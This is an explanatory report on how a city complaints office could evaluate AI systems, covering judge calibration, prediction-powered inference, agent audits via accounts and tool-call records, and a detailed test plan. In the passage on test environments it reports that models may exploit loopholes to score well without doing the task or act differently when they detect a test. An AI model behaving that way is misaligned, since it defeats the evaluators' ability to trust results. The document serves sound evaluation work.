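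Few evaluators know a judge's specificity that precisely. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether items from different peer reviews were similar, and checked it on 164 human-labelled pairs. The model was right on 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, which gives rates close to those in the example. But with three errors in 94, the true specificity could be anywhere from about 91% to 99%. If the office had calibrated its judge on a set of that size and the judge flagged 5% of its letters, the share that were actually bad could be anywhere from zero to 5%. To know the false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point, the office would need people to label about 4,500 good letters, which would take 150 hours.

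The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on every kind of letter, which may not be true. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect research integrity, two judges agreed on 96.3% of responses overall but on 92.4% when the prompt's improper aim was disguised. Agreement between judges and people was also lowest for those prompts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one calibration set for several models requires assuming that the judge treats them all alike. If the office changes the model that writes its letters, it should measure the judge's error rates again.

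A different estimator, prediction-powered inference, starts from human ratings and uses the judge only to adjust them. In its simplest form,

estimate = human rate in the sample + (judge's rate on all letters − judge's rate in the sample).

Suppose clerks find that 2.0% of 1,000 randomly chosen letters are bad. The judge flags 4.6% of those letters and 5.0% of all 20,000 that the model wrote. Adding the difference between the judge's two rates to the clerks' rate gives an estimate of 2.4%. The judge's false alarms largely cancel out because they raise both of its rates. This method suits the office better than the first correction if clerks can label a random sample of the office's own letters, but the 1,000 human ratings still limit the estimate's precision.

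### Agents: the accounts and the record

The most direct way to test an agent is to check what it changed, regardless of what it wrote. An office testing an agent that issues refunds can run it on a copy of the payments system and have a program compare the final accounts with the expected ones. The agent gets no credit for saying it issued a refund if the payment isn't in the accounts.

This check can miss what the agent did along the way. If the agent opens another resident's file and then refunds the right person, the accounts will still be correct. So the office also needs the whole record of tool calls, including their arguments and results. Rules can scan all of it for forbidden actions, but they find only the violations someone thought to describe.

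Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a study that combined such methods. The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, running each task five times. A language model then read the full records, quoted evidence of any violation and rated its severity. On τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, and final accuracy scores alone did not reveal them. Such an auditor is still an LLM judge, so the office would have to check its findings against those of human reviewers.

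Repeating tasks also shows whether failures are predictable. Two agents might both average 70% accuracy, one by always succeeding on the same 70% of tasks and the other by having a 70% chance of success on every task. Users could give the first agent only the tasks it handles well. They could not do that with the second, which would succeed in all five runs of a task repeated five times only 17% of the time.

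The Princeton researchers found that accuracy rose steadily across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while consistency and their other measures of reliability improved only slightly. They call the results preliminary, and newer models may do better. They also found that errors in τ-bench's answer key made agents look overconfident, because some agents that were confident and right were marked wrong. Before the office blames its agent for a wrong balance, someone should confirm that the expected balance was right.

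Test environments can also give misleading results. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, builds on the NIST draft. It warns that models may find loopholes that earn a high score without doing the task, or behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. It recommends reading the records of failed and unusual runs. The office would also need to use realistic complaints and account names, since a name like "Test Resident 1" could reveal the test.

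### Closed tests of open systems

Evaluators often use closed tests even for products that generate free text. A multiple-choice question about refund policy can test whether a model identifies the right rule, but not whether it would invent a promise or reveal another resident's address when replying to a complaint. The question also supplies options that a resident's complaint won't include, and the model's position may differ when it has to generate its own answer.

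Bean and colleagues recorded the answer formats in the 445 benchmarks they reviewed.

| Answer format | Benchmarks using it at least partly | Benchmarks using only this format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free response | 46.4% | 17.8% |
| Multiple choice | 40.0% | 18.5% |
| Short free response | 38.5% | 13.2% |
| Structured, such as JSON | 21.1% | 8.6% |

Scoring methods were more closed than answer formats. Exact matching contributed to the score in 81.3% of benchmarks and was the only metric in 40.7%, while 17.1% used an LLM judge and 13.0% used human ratings. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Their codebook has no question about whether the format matched the ability a benchmark claimed to measure, so these figures don't show how often it did.

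The review also reports that 31.2% of benchmarks compared their results with a more realistic setting, but this appears to overstate how many did. The codebook counts 142 such cases. In 119 of them, the reviewers had judged the benchmark itself to be realistic, and only the other 23 involved a comparison with anything else. All these percentages are approximate, since agreement between reviewers was moderate on the 46 papers that two of them read.

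A closed test is still the right choice when the deployed output is also closed. The office should test its fraud label with the same prompt, options and decoding rules that it will use in deployment. Asking the model for an essay about fraud would be a worse test, even if it looked more natural.

A closed test can also be right when easy repetition matters more than realism. Suppose the office wants to know whether an update has lowered accuracy from 95% to 93%. If it tests the old and new versions on separate samples, it needs about 2,200 cases per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. A program can score that many labels overnight, but reading that many letters at two minutes each would take 74 hours per version. A closed test works well for detecting such a drop, although a good result doesn't prove that the letters are unchanged, as the experiments with pruned models showed.

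The office risks measuring only what a machine can score. The International Network recommends deciding explicitly whether to automate, checking automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample, and using automated tests alongside periodic human review.

### A test plan for the complaints office

No public benchmark contains this city's refund rules, so the office has to build its own test. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes NIST's draft four-stage method for organizations that want a customized assessment.

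The plan below assumes seven districts of similar size and about 1,000 cases a week. Its thresholds are examples. A city that could release a frozen refund within an hour might reasonably accept more errors.

| | Fraud label | Free reply, sent automatically | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What to sample | 2,100 honest claims, 300 from each district, and 200 proven frauds | 3,000 different past complaints | 200 ordinary complaints and 50 difficult ones, on a copy of the payments system |
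| How to score | Error table for each district | Judge screens every letter for serious failures; clerks read all flagged letters and 300 others | Program compares final accounts and checks every call; clerks read all failed runs and 100 others |
| How many runs | One per claim, plus nine repeats for 100 claims | One per complaint | Five per complaint, 1,250 in total |
| What blocks release | 14 or more honest claims flagged, or nine or more in one district | One confirmed serious failure | One serious violation, or fewer than 225 complaints handled correctly in all five runs |

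The office should keep these cases separate from any it used to adjust the prompt. The International Network calls tuning and testing on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

To test the label, two clerks should settle the status of each claim without seeing the model's answer. The limit is 14 wrong flags because, with 13 or fewer among 2,100 honest claims, the office can be 95% confident that the true rate of wrong flags is below 1%. A label with a true rate of 0.5% would pass about 83% of the time. The test for individual districts is weaker. A district where the label wrongly flagged 3% of honest claims would reach nine errors only slightly more than half the time, so the office should keep counting errors after release. The repeats show whether the same claim gets the same label each time. The office can compare the label's results on the 200 frauds with its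 current manual checks to judge whether the label catches enough fraud to be worth using.

Even a label that passes could freeze almost ten legitimate refunds a week, so a clerk should check each "yes" before it stops a payment.

**The free reply.** Serious failures would include promising something the city doesn't owe, disclosing another resident's data or giving a false deadline for an appeal. Here the judge is more useful for finding bad letters than for estimating their number. If its specificity is 0.97, it will wrongly flag about 90 of the 3,000 letters. Clerks can read those and the 300 others in 13 hours, compared with 100 hours for all 3,000.

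The office first has to measure the judge's sensitivity, but real failures may be too rare for that. Clerks could plant errors in 100 letters and require the judge to catch at least 90. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, which is one reason to also read some unflagged letters. If the judge does catch 90% of real failures and clerks confirm none, the true failure rate is probably below 0.11%, or about one letter a week.

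Even a model that made only one serious error per 10,000 letters would have about a one-in-four chance of failing this test. If a clerk approved every letter before it went out, the office could start with 300 letters and have clerks read them all.

The difficult complaints used to test the agent should include failed payment lookups, approvals that expire partway through a task, and requests for money or data that the resident has no right to. A serious violation means paying the wrong person, disclosing someone else's data, or bypassing a required approval.

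Passing the test would not justify letting the agent pay refunds without approval. The five runs of each complaint are not independent, so if the test finds no violations, the cautious upper limit on the rate of serious violations is 3/250, or 1.2%, rather than 3/1,250. At 1,000 cases a week, that could mean up to 12 serious violations a week. The office should at first let the agent only propose refunds, with a clerk approving each one.

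The approvals then serve as a larger test on real complaints. After three weeks, the office would have about 3,000 proposals, and if none contained a serious error, the limit would fall to 0.1%. This works only if the clerks check each proposal, so a supervisor should slip some wrong ones into the queue and count how many the clerks catch.

The office needs to rerun the relevant test after any change to the model, the prompt or the tools. Providers can also update a hosted model themselves, so the office should fix the model version where the provider allows this. Where the provider doesn't, testing the model on a small set of labelled claims every night would give some warning of a change.
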